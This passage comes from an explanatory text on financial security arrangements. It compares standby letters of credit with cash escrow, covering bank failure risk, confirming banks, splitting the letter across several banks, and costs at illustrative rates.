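T also depends on the bank's solvency. In *FDIC v Philadelphia Gear* (1986), a seller held a $145,200 standby from Oklahoma's Penn Square Bank, which failed in 1982. The US Supreme Court held that federal deposit insurance didn't cover the letter, which the buyer had backed only with a promise to repay any drawing. Insurance would hardly help T anyway, since the usual limit is $250,000.

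Contracts often require a bank with at least an A rating from Standard & Poor's or Moody's. T could also ask for a confirming bank, which would owe T the same $100 million if D's bank failed, though D would have to pay a second fee. Or D could provide four $25 million letters from different banks. T would then have to present its documents four times, but would lose at most a quarter of the money if one bank failed.

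A duty to replace the letter within 30 days of a downgrade would help if the bank weakened slowly, but not much if it collapsed over a weekend.

### When cash in escrow is better

D could do without the bank's promise by depositing $100 million with an escrow agent. The agent would pay T on receiving an adverse certificate and return the money to D at the end of the term. As Cavanaugh and colleagues point out, the agent's credit rating doesn't matter because it never promises to pay from its own funds. It does matter where the agent keeps the money, and short-term government bonds in a separate account would be safer than a bank deposit.

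Escrow suits a long commitment because D has already handed over the money. The agent doesn't have to decide each year whether D is still a good credit risk, and D can't refuse to reimburse anybody. But the escrow instructions need to be written as carefully as a letter of credit. If the agent had to pay "when D is in breach", the agent would probably hold the money until D and T agreed or a court decided.

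The cost of a letter depends mainly on D's credit. At the invented rates of 8% and 4%, keeping $100 million in escrow would cost D $4 million a year plus the agent's fee. A letter without collateral would cost $1 million, and one with full cash collateral would cost $5 million. An established company with strong credit should therefore choose the letter. A start-up with plenty of investors' money but no profits would probably do better with escrow, because its bank would ask for the cash anyway.
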